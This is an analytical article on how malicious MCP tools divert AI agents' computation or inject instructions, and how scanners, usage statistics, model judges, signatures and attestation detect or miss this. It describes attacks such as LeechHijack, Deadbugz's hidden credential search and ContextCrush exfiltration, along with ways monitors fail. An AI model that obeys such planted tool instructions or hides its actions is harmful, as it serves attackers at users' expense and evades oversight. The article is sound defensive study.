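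Longer tasks also improve the economics for the attacker, because they spread the cost of rereading the context over more output. The earlier example had a context of 5,000 tokens, a question of 150 and an answer of 50. If the answer ran to 5,000 tokens instead, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, a million such diversions would cost users about $33,900 at GLM's official price. The attacker would save about $22,600 compared with the official price, or $1,070 compared with the reseller's. Users would now lose only $1.50 for each dollar the attacker saves at the official price.

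It is unclear whether agents would do this much work for a stranger, because Zhang and colleagues tested only one-step questions. Length alone may not be an obstacle, since agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment wrote thousands of tokens into the inputs of a single tool call and the monitors seldom flagged it. But writing out a list is much easier than a task such as translating a document correctly in the middle of someone else's work.

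Small gains add up across many victims. Zenity counted 1.7 million installs for one family of malicious skills. At that scale, one short diversion per install per day would save the publisher about $17,000 a month at GLM's official price, or $800 at the reseller's, which might well cover the costs. Those skills stole credentials instead, which makes sense because a publisher whose code runs on the user's machine can often reach API keys, and the key stolen from METR was worth more than two years of such diversions.

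Diversion therefore makes the most sense for the publisher of a popular remote tool, who cannot read the user's keys but can return text to the model. It may also suit a publisher who would rather not steal credentials. For most others, Zhang and colleagues' claim is true only in the narrow sense that the answers have some value.

### Cases outside the laboratory

No public report appears to confirm that an MCP tool has used its results to get a real user's agent to work on someone else's task. The 2026 incidents involving MCP were of other kinds. CrowdStrike's decoys caught an attempt to plant a malicious MCP server configuration that would have stolen settings from the machine. Bitsight found forum members discussing a campaign with about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers and spread malware. Symantec lists exposed MCP servers among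 the systems that attackers search for when they want a model to use. ClawSwarm comes closer, but there is little evidence that the agents it enrolled did any work for it.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that diversion doesn't happen. METR took three weeks to notice a loss of $29,000 a day, and a user who lost 20 cents a month would have much less reason to investigate. Anyone who did investigate would need logs with the full text of each tool result.

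## What code scanners, usage statistics and log reviews detect

A user or company that suspects a tool can check it in three ways. A scanner inspects the tool's code or description, usually before anyone installs it. Usage statistics show whether an agent uses more tokens with the tool than without it. In a log review, a person or a model judge reads the text that passed between the agent and its tools. Zhang and colleagues tried all three on LeechHijack and got very different results.

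### Scanners that look for known patterns

Most scanners for MCP servers look for signs of known attacks. They may search the source code for calls that run system commands, or the tool descriptions for phrases that read like instructions to a model. Diversion produces few of these signs. The description can be harmless, and the extra task isn't in the code because the publisher's server sends it while the tool runs. The code does contact an outside server and return what it receives, but so does the code of a legitimate search tool.

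Zhang and colleagues ran two scanners. MCP-watch, which audits source code, reported 13 problems in the clean tools, ten of high severity and three of medium. It reported the same number in the altered tools, with the same breakdown by severity and category, so it did not detect the change. Several of its findings were false alarms, and a user who took them seriously would have rejected the clean tools too.

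MCP-scan gave one warning, which was unrelated to the diversion. It flagged "dangerous words that could be used for prompt injection" in the description of a calculator, which listed the four operations the calculator supports. Zhang and colleagues attribute the warning to the mathematical symbols, but the warning refers to words, and the description contains "IMPORTANT" in capitals, which seems a more likely cause.

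Scanners have also done badly on cruder attacks. MCP-scan detected four of the 120 malicious servers that Zhao and colleagues generated for *When MCP Servers Attack*. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on servers with tampered code. It flagged 15.9% of real cases (its recall) and had a false-positive rate of 16.3%, so an alarm gave practically no information about whether code had been tampered with.

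King and colleagues explain that the scanner examined only the list of tools each server advertised, which can stay the same when the code changes. It might perform better with access to the source code. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) say the Cisco scanner also compares the flow of data through each function with the function's documentation. Citing *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), they add that scanners disagree widely with each other.

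### Comparing a tool's description with its code

Some newer programs look for mismatches between a tool's description and what its code does, so they don't need a list of known attacks. These mismatches matter because the agent's model chooses tools by their descriptions and normally doesn't read the code.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, built a program called MCPDiFF. It traces which functions in a server call which others, uses a language model to describe what each chain of functions does, and checks how much of this the server's documentation mentions. In 1,393 of the 10,240 servers they examined (13.6%), the documentation mentioned less than 80% of what the functions do. One server offered access to a stock-trading service, but its documentation left out the functions that submit and cancel orders.

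Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal definition. A tool *T* is inconsistent if

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is what the tool does, Ψ is the set of its side effects, and the subscripts distinguish the described behavior from the code's actual behavior. The symbol ∨ means "or". In words, the tool either does a different job from the one described or has side effects that are missing from the description.

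Their program, DCIChecker, collects a tool's description and the code that runs when an agent calls it, following helper functions up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the two are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it prompts the model again to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker found 192 of 197 real mismatches, a recall of 97.5%. Their own version of MCPDiFF found 90, and four scanners designed for other problems found between 5 and 50. The 97.5% figure overstates DCIChecker's recall for MCP tools in general. The researchers hand-checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found five missed mismatches among the passed tools. But in the full collection, DCIChecker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. If it missed mismatches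 in 2.5% of all passed tools, as in the sample, it missed about 380 of some 2,200 mismatches, and its recall was closer to 83%.

That would still be far better than the pattern scanners, and diversion does produce the signal this method is designed to detect. The expense-formatting tool is described as producing a table, but its code also fetches text from an outside server, gives that text to the agent and sends the agent's reply back. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, these are an undeclared function and an undeclared flow of data. DCIChecker detected 38 of 40 artificial examples of undeclared functions and all 40 of undeclared data flows. Neither its tests nor MCPDiFF's included a tool that diverts computation, so their detection rates for such tools are unknown. Diversion would be harder to detect in a search tool than in a formatting tool, because a search tool is openly described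 as fetching outside text and returning it.

A mismatch between a tool's description and its code is also weak evidence of bad intent. DCIChecker found at least one mismatch in 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%. This is much higher than MCPDiFF's 13.6%, partly because one inconsistent tool is enough to count a server. The most common kind, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that listed more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter, and many of those may be due to carelessness, as with the converter that was described as processing PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Someone looking for diversion of an agent's computation would have to sort through many tools that were badly documented without bad intent.

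Neither program can inspect a remote server's code, because that code stays on the publisher's machine. If the publisher also posts the source, a scan covers the posted version, which may not be the one running. The set of remote servers also changes quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which probed MCP servers on the open internet, found a turnover of 41.6% between two runs about three days apart.

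Testers can still call a remote tool and examine its replies. Ananto and colleagues do this with fuzzing, which means sending a program many unusual inputs to provoke errors. When their program, ToFu, has no access to a tool's code, it checks whether the tool accepts inputs that its own description rules out. The researchers found security bugs in 343 tools on 118 of 273 open-source servers. But ToFu tests whether a tool handles hostile input safely, so a tool could pass and still send the agent someone else's work to do.

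### Why one expensive run proves little

Checking usage statistics does not require any code. Diversion increases an agent's consumption, since the model rereads its context to answer the extra question, but the increase is hard to detect because ordinary consumption varies far more.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens would stand out. They ran each user task five times and recorded the tokens used. They then compared the number of tokens one diversion adds with the distance from the median to the top of the interquartile range, the span that contains the middle half of a set of values. One diversion fit within that distance for every category of tool, and as many as eight fit for browser tools. They conclude that a single diversion is statistically indistinguishable from normal noise.

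For a single run, this is convincing. A quarter of honest runs lie above the interquartile range by definition, so any practical alarm would have to be set higher still. Five runs locate the range only roughly, but a more exact range would probably not change the conclusion. (The paper also states the criterion as a formula, which as printed would allow a deviation as large as the upper end of the range itself. That is much looser than the comparison the researchers actually report.)

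In the local DeepSeek agent with research tools, one diversion during a GAIA task used 8,453 tokens, about a tenth of the 85,286 tokens in a normal run. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations only for running times, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 40,000 tokens. If token use follows a bell curve, a diverted run would then use more tokens than a normal one only 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Averages over many runs would show the difference more reliably, because the average of 100 runs has a tenth of the standard deviation of one run.

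A tester who compares a group of honest runs with a group of diverted ones can calculate how many are needed in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40,000 / 8,453)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. The last factor is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the difference, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed.

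The assumed standard deviation could easily be too low. Running times in this set-up had a standard deviation slightly larger than their average, and if token use varied as much, each group would need nearly 1,700 runs. But much of that variation comes from differences between tasks, which a tester can remove by running each task with and without the suspect tool and comparing the two runs. If repeated runs of one task have a standard deviation of 20,000 tokens, about 90 pairs are enough.

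A person who gives an agent one such task a day would need almost two years to complete 700 runs. A marketplace could complete them in a day, using about 63 million tokens, which would cost around $70 at GLM's official input price. So usage statistics are much more practical for organizations that test tools for many users than for any one user.

The calculation requires a clean baseline, a set of runs known to contain no diversion. A user who has only used the suspect version of a tool doesn't have one. Another publisher's tool could substitute, but then a difference might only mean that one tool returns longer results. A new model or a change to the host can also shift normal consumption, which makes old runs a poor comparison. METR's researchers overlooked a much larger loss partly because their normal consumption was so high.

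The other condition is that total consumption rises by the diverted amount, which did not always happen in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. In the set-up used for this example, the total for GAIA tasks rose by 19,884 tokens, more than twice the number used by one diversion. At that rate, about 64 runs per group would be enough. For GPQA tasks with the same tools, the total fell by 7,390 tokens, so more runs would not have helped a tester looking for an increase.

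Sampling is easier to monitor because each request arrives separately. Unit 42 recommends flagging requests that use more tokens than normal or come unusually often, and setting token limits for each type of operation. A limit suited to code summaries would probably have blocked or shortened the hidden story in Unit 42's test.

### Having a model read the logs

A log of every tool result and tool call contains the diverted task and its answer. A reader can see that an agent sent to look up a museum's opening hours also answered a question about chemistry. Reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues used a model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as a judge. It read the full record of each finished run and answered only "true" or "false".

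They tried two prompts. The direct prompt asked whether the log showed a high probability of a backdoor attack through tool calls. The indirect prompt asked whether the agent had strayed from the user's task and used unnecessary resources. The logs came from two agents, OpenManus and the more complex OWL, each running on Qwen and on Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues summarize the results with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

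F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a judge scores close to 1 only if it has few misses and few false alarms. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows how many alarms would be real if diversion affected 1% of runs.

| Prompt | Agent and model | Diverted runs caught | Benign runs cleared | F1 | Real alarms at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
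| Direct | OpenManus, Qwen | 96.08% | 95.10% | 0.96 | 16.5% |
| Direct | OpenManus, Gemini | 68.63% | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Direct | OWL, Qwen | 38.61% | 91.18% | 0.52 | 4.2% |
| Direct | OWL, Gemini | 39.60% | 94.12% | 0.54 | 6.4% |
| Indirect | OpenManus, Qwen | 100% | 6.86% | 0.68 | 1.1% |
| Indirect | OpenManus, Gemini | 99.10% | 27.45% | 0.73 | 1.4% |
| Indirect | OWL, Qwen | 100% | 31.37% | 0.74 | 1.5% |
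| Indirect | OWL, Gemini | 100% | 10.78% | 0.69 | 1.1% |

With the direct prompt, the judge did very well on OpenManus running Qwen but missed about three-fifths of the diverted runs in OWL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OWL's complicated history hides signs of the attack. With the indirect prompt, the judge caught nearly all the diverted runs but cleared only 19% of benign logs on average. Agents often take unnecessary steps even when they are not under attack, so a judge that looks for wasted work will find plenty of it in benign runs too.

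Both prompts have an average F1 of 0.71, but the indirect one performed poorly. The scores are consistent with a test that used equal numbers of diverted and benign logs, about 100 of each per set-up. In such a test, a judge that always answered "true" would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67, and the indirect prompt did barely better than that.

Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect of wording when they compared tool descriptions with code. On real tools, asking whether the two were consistent found 47% of the mismatches with few false alarms, while asking whether they were inconsistent found all of them with many more false alarms. Combining the two questions, and using a further prompt to settle conflicts, kept most of the advantages of both. Zhang and colleagues did not try this method, but it might improve a judge of agent logs, especially since they told theirs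 not to explain its answers, which left no reasons to compare.

### Most alarms are false when diversion is rare

The experiment used equal numbers of diverted and benign logs, but diversion is presumably rare in ordinary use. Suppose an organization reviews 10,000 runs, of which 1%, or 100, contain a diversion. At its best, the judge caught 96.08% of diverted runs and cleared 95.10% of benign ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag 96 of the 100 diverted runs and wrongly flag 485 of the 9,900 benign ones. About one in six of the 581 alarms would be real.

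If only one run in a thousand were diverted, about one alarm in 52 would be real. With the indirect prompt, if 1% of runs were diverted, the judge would flag more than 8,000 of the 10,000 runs, and a flagged run would be hardly more likely to contain a diversion than one picked at random.

For OpenManus with Gemini, the judge cleared every benign run, which would remove this problem if the result held up. But a judge that wrongly flags 3% of benign logs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. With a 3% error rate, fewer than a fifth of the alarms would be real.

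An organization can do much better by judging each tool over several runs instead of judging single runs. If a tool diverts the agent in every run and the judge performs as it did at its best, the judge would raise between nine and ten alarms in ten runs on average, compared with about one alarm in every twenty runs of an honest tool. If the organization acted only when at least five of the ten runs set off an alarm, it would wrongly accuse about one honest tool in 17,000. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is optimistic because an honest tool whose results look strange may set off the judge every time. A person should therefore read some of the flagged logs before anyone removes the tool.

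Reviewing every run would also be expensive. A diversion makes the user pay for roughly one extra reading of the agent's context, and the judge has to read that context too. If the two models are priced the same, reviewing a run costs about as much as a diversion. If 1% of runs were diverted, the user would spend roughly $100 on reviews for each dollar lost to diversion. Using a cheaper judge or reviewing a random sample of runs would reduce the expense, which is easier to justify if the same review also looks for stolen data.

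Other detectors use more than the conversation. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* describes Connor, a program that traces what a tool does and flags behavior that departs from its intended function. Connor reached an F1 score of 94.6% on a test collection and found two malicious servers in real use.

King and colleagues recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another machine. In 4,047 agent sessions, detectors that used both system calls and the agent's own records generally did better than detectors that used only one. The 12 kinds of attack they studied did not include compute diversion, but recording system calls could help detect it. If a local formatting tool contacted an outside server, the system calls would show this even if the conversation did not. A remote tool would leave no such record, because its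 system calls take place on the publisher's machine.

### How far "practically undetectable" is true

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call LeechHijack "practically undetectable" by existing code audits and runtime monitoring. Their evidence on code audits supports this only for the two scanners they ran. It does not cover programs that compare a tool's description with its code, which might well flag a local tool of this kind.

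The claim about runtime monitoring is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report no test of a monitoring product, and their analysis of token use shows only that one diversion is hard to spot. Their own judge caught 96% of diverted runs in one set-up. This judge was not an existing defense, but it consisted of a short prompt to a commercially available model. They also claim in their introduction that such an attack leaves no harmful artifacts in logs, although the judge detected it from the logs alone.

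The judge's poor results on OWL and the number of false alarms to expect when diversion is rare better support their view. Zhang and colleagues also designed LeechHijack to be inconspicuous, and a real publisher could adapt a tool to whatever checks become common. On this evidence, diversion is hard to detect reliably with few resources, but it is far from invisible.

Detection also depends on who keeps the records. If a provider hosts the agent, the user may have only a monthly usage total, in which case only the provider can compare individual runs or review their logs.

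## Proving who made a tool and which code it runs

Scanners, usage statistics and log reviews help detect signs of misuse. A client can also require proof of who published a tool and which code it runs before an agent relies on it. Most such proofs use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a particular file, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

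### Verified names in the MCP Registry

Every name in the official MCP Registry begins with an account or domain that the publisher must control. To publish io.github.alice/weather-server, a person must log in to GitHub as alice. A company that wants a name under its own domain creates a pair of keys. It puts the public key in the domain's DNS records (the internet's address directory) or in a file on its website, and uses the private key to sign its login. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature. Only an owner of a GitHub organization can now publish or overwrite servers under the organization's name.

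The registry also checks that a listing and its package belong together. According to Model Context Protocol, an npm package must contain a field with the server's registry name. Model Context Protocol's *Package types* describes a similar label for Docker images. Only someone who can publish the package can add the field, so a stranger cannot list another person's package as their own.

These checks prove only that whoever published the listing controlled the account or domain at the time, not that alice is honest or has any connection with the companies her tool mentions. The copied Postmark server could have passed under its publisher's own GitHub name, and a user would have had to notice that the name did not begin with Postmark's domain. An attacker who stole alice's account would also pass them.

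### Package signatures and build records

A signature on the package itself shows whether anyone has altered the file since the publisher released it. Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, lets publishers sign packages without guarding a private key for years:

1. The publisher, or more often the automated job that builds the package, logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub.
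2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this account to a new public key and expires after a few minutes.
3. The job signs the package with the matching private key, then discards the key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. Anyone who downloads the package can check the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

This proves that someone logged in as that account signed this exact file at about that time. It does not show what is in the file or how the publisher made it.

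SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording which code went into a tool. The service that builds the package writes a provenance statement with the package's hash, the source repository, the exact revision of the code and the build process. A user can then check that the package was built from the public source code and not from a copy that someone changed before uploading. At Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service must sign it, and at Level 3 the service must also prevent the build's own steps from accessing its signing key.

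A malicious package can still have a correct build record. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP launched a self-spreading attack through the npm packages of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. According to the security company Deepwatch, the group's methods include hijacking OIDC, the login protocol that build jobs use to identify themselves. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) warns that attackers who take over a build process can produce malicious packages with valid signatures. The signatures are valid because the real build service made them. OffSeq therefore advises developers not to treat npm's Sigstore badges as a sign of safety, and to compare their packages' hashes with those of known good versions.

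### Lock files and a server that kept changing

Developers can automate that comparison with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. The installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. This proves that the installed packages are the ones on the list, but not who wrote them or what they do.

A lock file only helps if the installer reads it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes an MCP server in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. The server's configuration named one fixed release and nobody changed it, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP software kit.

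James Lagermann, who found the problem, traced it to the launcher uvx. The project had a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored it and installed from the package's declared dependencies, so it chose the versions of about 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the store still held 19 builds of the same release.

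Nineteen builds in five weeks is about one every 44 hours. If an attacker replaced one of the open packages with a malicious version that stayed online for six hours, there would be about a 14% chance of a rebuild in that time, assuming rebuilds at regular intervals. The damage could have been serious on this workstation, because its MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Corelight did not report malicious code in any of the 15 sets.

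The problem is probably common. Lagermann reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation of 23 would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The servers came from two vendors' catalogs and Corelight's lab, so they were not a random sample. But the Lean community (2025), which develops software for checking mathematical proofs, ran into the same behavior when uvx automatically updated a dependency and broke an MCP server. The developer fixed the server by requiring one exact version of the MCP kit.

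Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, found further cases by repeatedly sending the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though each server stayed at a fixed version. Three of these changed after a reinstallation because the servers' software kit accepted two major versions of an input-checking library. Those three changes affected only error messages, and a complete lock file would have prevented them.

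Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to an exact revision of the source code, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly instead of through uvx, and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and each time the installed packages matched the list from the first day. Packages should stay the same when a server downloads nothing at startup, so the result mainly shows that freezing is practical.

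The drawback of freezing code is that it becomes outdated. On the day the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched, including some that mattered for security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updated the next morning, which is more work than most users will do for a weather tool.

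### Tool definitions and Deadbugz

Even a fully locked server can change the descriptions it sends to the model. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, August 2026) describes a server called productivity-suite, which offered one tool to format text and another to summarize it. After a client's third tool call, the server replaced its harmless tool descriptions with instructions to search the user's machine for passwords and cloud credentials and hide the search from the user.

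A person or scanner inspecting the definitions at connection time would have found nothing wrong. Checking the server's package against a hash would not have helped, because the code contained the instructions from the start and never changed. But a client that stored a hash of each approved definition and checked the definitions against those hashes whenever the server sent a new list would have detected the change before the model read it. Fogel recommends this check and says clients should ask for approval again before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions.

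The comparison must include everything the server sends as instructions. Productivity-suite also changed its prompts, which are ready-made templates that a server offers to users. A client that compared only tool definitions would have missed those changes.

Deadbugz is good evidence that the trick works, but not that it has worked on real users. Its operator proposed 23 changes to other people's projects within about 75 minutes. Of these changes, 17 would have added the remote server to a project's configuration. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, no project had accepted any of them through GitHub's merge function, and 19 were closed.

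A more complete proposal came a year earlier from Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. It combines a signature with a stored hash:

1. The publisher signs the tool's definition, including its description, inputs, outputs, version number and the permissions it needs.
2. The client checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the definition if the check fails.
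3. If the user has approved this version before, the client compares the definition's hash with the stored one. If they differ, it reports tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. A new version also needs approval.
4. The client stores the approved version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

The signature proves that the holder of the publisher's key wrote the definition, and the stored hash proves that the user approved that same definition. Deadbugz shows why a client needs both checks, because its operator could have signed the harmless and the malicious definitions with the same key.

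Neither proves anything about the code behind the definition. To illustrate a rug pull, Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose publisher changes the server so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information. ETDI alone would miss this change because the definition stays the same. The proposal allows the definition to include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of how other programs communicate with it, but the tool could secretly search a folder without any change to the contract. Something else would have to enforce the permissions in the definition and stop the tool from opening the folder.

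Re-approval also depends on people reading the requests, which may come often. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP Registry and found that 40.6% had silently changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. These changes were to registry listings, which don't contain tool definitions, so definitions may change more or less often. If definitions change at a similar rate, many users will soon approve the requests without reading them.

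*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) leaves more of the decision to an administrator. A server publishes a signed document stating its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks that it trusts the signer, that the signer may vouch for that level of sensitivity, and that the signature is valid. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any others. For example, an agent connected to Google's mail server could search messages and create drafts, but the host would block a request to delete everything before sending it, even if the server offered a tool for that.

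In Metere's own tests, the host refused every forged document and every attempt to call an unlisted tool. "Attested" here means that a document is signed, not that hardware has confirmed which code the server runs. Metere acknowledges that the system cannot stop a malicious server from misbehaving within the tools it has been granted.

### Hardware attestation of a remote server

A user can easily check a hash when the code is on their own disk. For a remote server, the user normally has to trust the operator's description of the code. Hardware attestation lets the user rely instead on a report signed by the server's processor.

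1. The operator starts the server in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the processor isolates from other software, including the operator's. As the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The client sends a random number, so that the server cannot answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the key that secures the connection. Its signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer.
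4. The client checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and confirms that its own connection uses the key in the report.
5. The client compares the measurement with an expected value.

If everything matches, a genuine processor started the expected code, and the client's connection ends inside the protected area. A client could use this to detect an operator who publishes clean source code but runs different code.

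The client needs a trustworthy expected value to compare with the measurement. If that value comes from the publisher, the check proves only that the server runs the code the publisher chose. An independent reviewer can calculate the value from the source code, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same program. The measurement usually covers what the machine loaded at the start. *MCP-38* notes that some servers load code while running. The original measurement would not cover that code, so the program would have to measure it as well.

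The client also has to trust the hardware, even though the tool's operator may have physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys used to sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key could forge these reports. An operator probably wouldn't go to this trouble to divert a few exam questions, but might do so to get access to an unreleased model.

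### What registries and clients use in late 2026

The official registry, which is still in preview, relies mainly on verified names. It requires a file hash only for MCPB bundles, and Model Context Protocol states that the registry does not validate this hash. The hash therefore protects a user only if the client compares it with the downloaded file. Model Context Protocol leaves code scanning to package registries and listing sites. Its published list of the registry group's work on trust covers login methods, name ownership, moderation and community reports, but does not mention build records or hardware attestation.

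npm supports Sigstore signatures and build records, so a server published there can have both, but Kraishan describes signing and provenance as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. The protocol doesn't include signed tool definitions either, and server identity is still among the topics its Security Interest Group is sorting and analyzing, according to Model Context Protocol. NHIMG's *New MCP spec shifts AI agent governance from trust to verification* describes a newer option that lets a client compare a live server with a published identity document. A client that makes this comparison would detect a server that starts to offer tools missing from the document.

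Some companies go further in their own products. Docker pins the servers in its MCP catalog to exact revisions of the source code and has AI agents review each proposed update, but a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that comments in the code could mislead the agents through prompt injection. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between agents and servers and raises an alert when a tool's schema differs from a stored baseline. Stanley reports in *MCP security isn't inevitable* that Microsoft has planned a registry of MCP servers for Windows that would require signed code and declared privileges.

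Individual users can add similar checks with small independent programs. mcpguards' *mcp-lock* records each npm server's exact version, its hash, and whether it has an attestation, but it cannot lock servers from PyPI. mcpseal checks each tool definition against a stored hash every time the server sends it, and blocks the definition if it does not match. No major MCP client or registry appears to require hardware attestation of remote servers.

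### A tool that passes every check

Suppose a remote tool looks up documentation for programming libraries. Its publisher uses a verified domain, signs the package and the tool's definition, provides a build record and locks every dependency. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, and an independent reviewer has read the source code and calculated the expected measurement. When an agent asks about a library, the tool fetches the current text from the publisher's database and returns it.

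The publisher later adds an exam question to the text in the database, with a request to send the answer in the next lookup. The client runs all its checks again.

| Mechanism | What the client confirms | Why the question makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Verified name | The publisher controls the domain | The same publisher added the question |
| Package signature | The publisher's account signed the package | The package is unchanged |
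| Build record | The package came from the public source code | The source code is unchanged |
| Lock file | Every dependency has the recorded hash | The dependencies are unchanged |
| Signed definition | The user approved this description and these inputs | The question arrives in a result |
| Hardware attestation | The remote machine started the reviewed code | The code fetches text, as the reviewer expected |

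Every check passes, and every one of them is correct. A tool's result depends on its code *c*, the agent's input *x* and any outside data *d*:

*r* = *F*(*c*, *x*, *d*)

The proofs fix *c*, and the host can record *x*. But if *d* can be any text, the publisher still largely decides what the model reads. The publisher can deliver the extra task, which Zhang and colleagues call δ, entirely through *d*, without changing the code.

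The text can also come from someone other than the publisher, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a malicious social media post. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a case called ContextCrush, in which an attacker hides instructions in a library on Context7, a documentation service, to make the agent copy local files to a GitHub page the attacker controls.

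The proofs are much stronger for a tool that needs no outside data. If the expense-formatting tool runs reviewed code and has no network access except its connection to the client, *d* drops out of the formula, and the tool's results depend only on that code and on input the host can see. An administrator could reasonably require attestation or a locked local copy for calculators and file converters, and use other protections for search tools.

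A client could also test a tool's behavior directly. Chen and colleagues record a trusted tool's responses to a set of requests, then secretly repeat some of the requests later and reject the tool if its responses have changed too much. Their system reduced the number of agent tasks with wrong values from 15 out of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools that had changed in ways the test requests didn't reveal.

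If a tool whose honest replies never vary added an extra task for one input in twenty, 32 randomly chosen test requests would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of revealing it. This assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the publisher cannot recognize them. But a documentation tool's replies are supposed to change. Seven tools changed in the eleven-week study, including three weather tools with updated content and a tool that recommended Amazon documentation. Within 55 days, the Amazon tool's responses differed completely from the recorded ones. Someone would have to read the new replies, not just compare them with the old ones, to tell an honest update from a planted question.

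### Tracing and withdrawing a bad tool

Defenders of these proofs can reply that a signature is meant to identify who is accountable for a malicious tool, not to show that a tool is honest. If researchers discover a malicious release, an administrator with lock files can search them for its hash and find every affected machine. The build record identifies the exact source code and build process, which may help to show whether the publisher or an intruder was responsible for the malicious code. The registry can remove the listing, and clients can refuse everything else signed by the same publisher.

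This argument is strong for known companies, which have customers and contracts to lose, but weaker for individuals, because a verified name often leads only to an account. Fogel linked Deadbugz to one GitHub account and an associated X account, but not to a named person. Its operator can open another GitHub account for free.

The means of withdrawing bad versions are also incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no vulnerability database for MCP servers and no standard configuration file where a program could look for those servers. The most common file name, mcp.json, appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that configured their servers in a file. General databases list malicious packages, including postmark-mcp, but a remote server may have no package to list. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) adds that no authority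 can impose secure versions, so users may reinstall a version with known flaws. Even Metere's system does not yet have a way to revoke an individual signed document.

Tracing is particularly hard for remote servers. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name. Most moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends treating a change of host as a new release that needs the user's consent. Some source code is also unavailable, since 2,548 of the 17,190 servers that named a usable GitHub repository pointed to one that no longer existed or could not be reached.

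Withdrawing a version of the documentation tool would achieve little, because the version is clean and any replacement could fetch the same text. Clients would have to stop trusting the publisher or the database instead. To justify that, someone must show what the server returned, but the publisher can delete the question from the database and deny it was ever there. A user may trust their own log, but an outsider may not, since the user could have edited it.

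A server that signed each result with its private key would provide better evidence, because the publisher could not easily disown the text. Microsoft's gateway specification includes signed messages, but it uses HMAC, in which sender and receiver share the same secret key. Either side could have produced the signature, so it cannot settle a dispute between them. Even a signed result would prove only what the tool sent. Charging the publisher for the work that followed would also require a record of which model calls the result caused, known as compute provenance.

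## Tracing and limiting what each tool makes the agent spend

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call for "computational provenance and resource attestation" without specifying either. The first corresponds to compute provenance, and the second would be a signed statement of how much computation each model call used. The host is the natural place to keep these records because it assembles the context and starts the model calls.

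### What the record would contain

A workable record would have one entry for each model call, containing:

1. The user's request and a number that identifies the run.
2. The origin of every item in the context, such as the host's instructions, the user, a tool's definition or a result from a named server.
3. The tool result that arrived just before the call.
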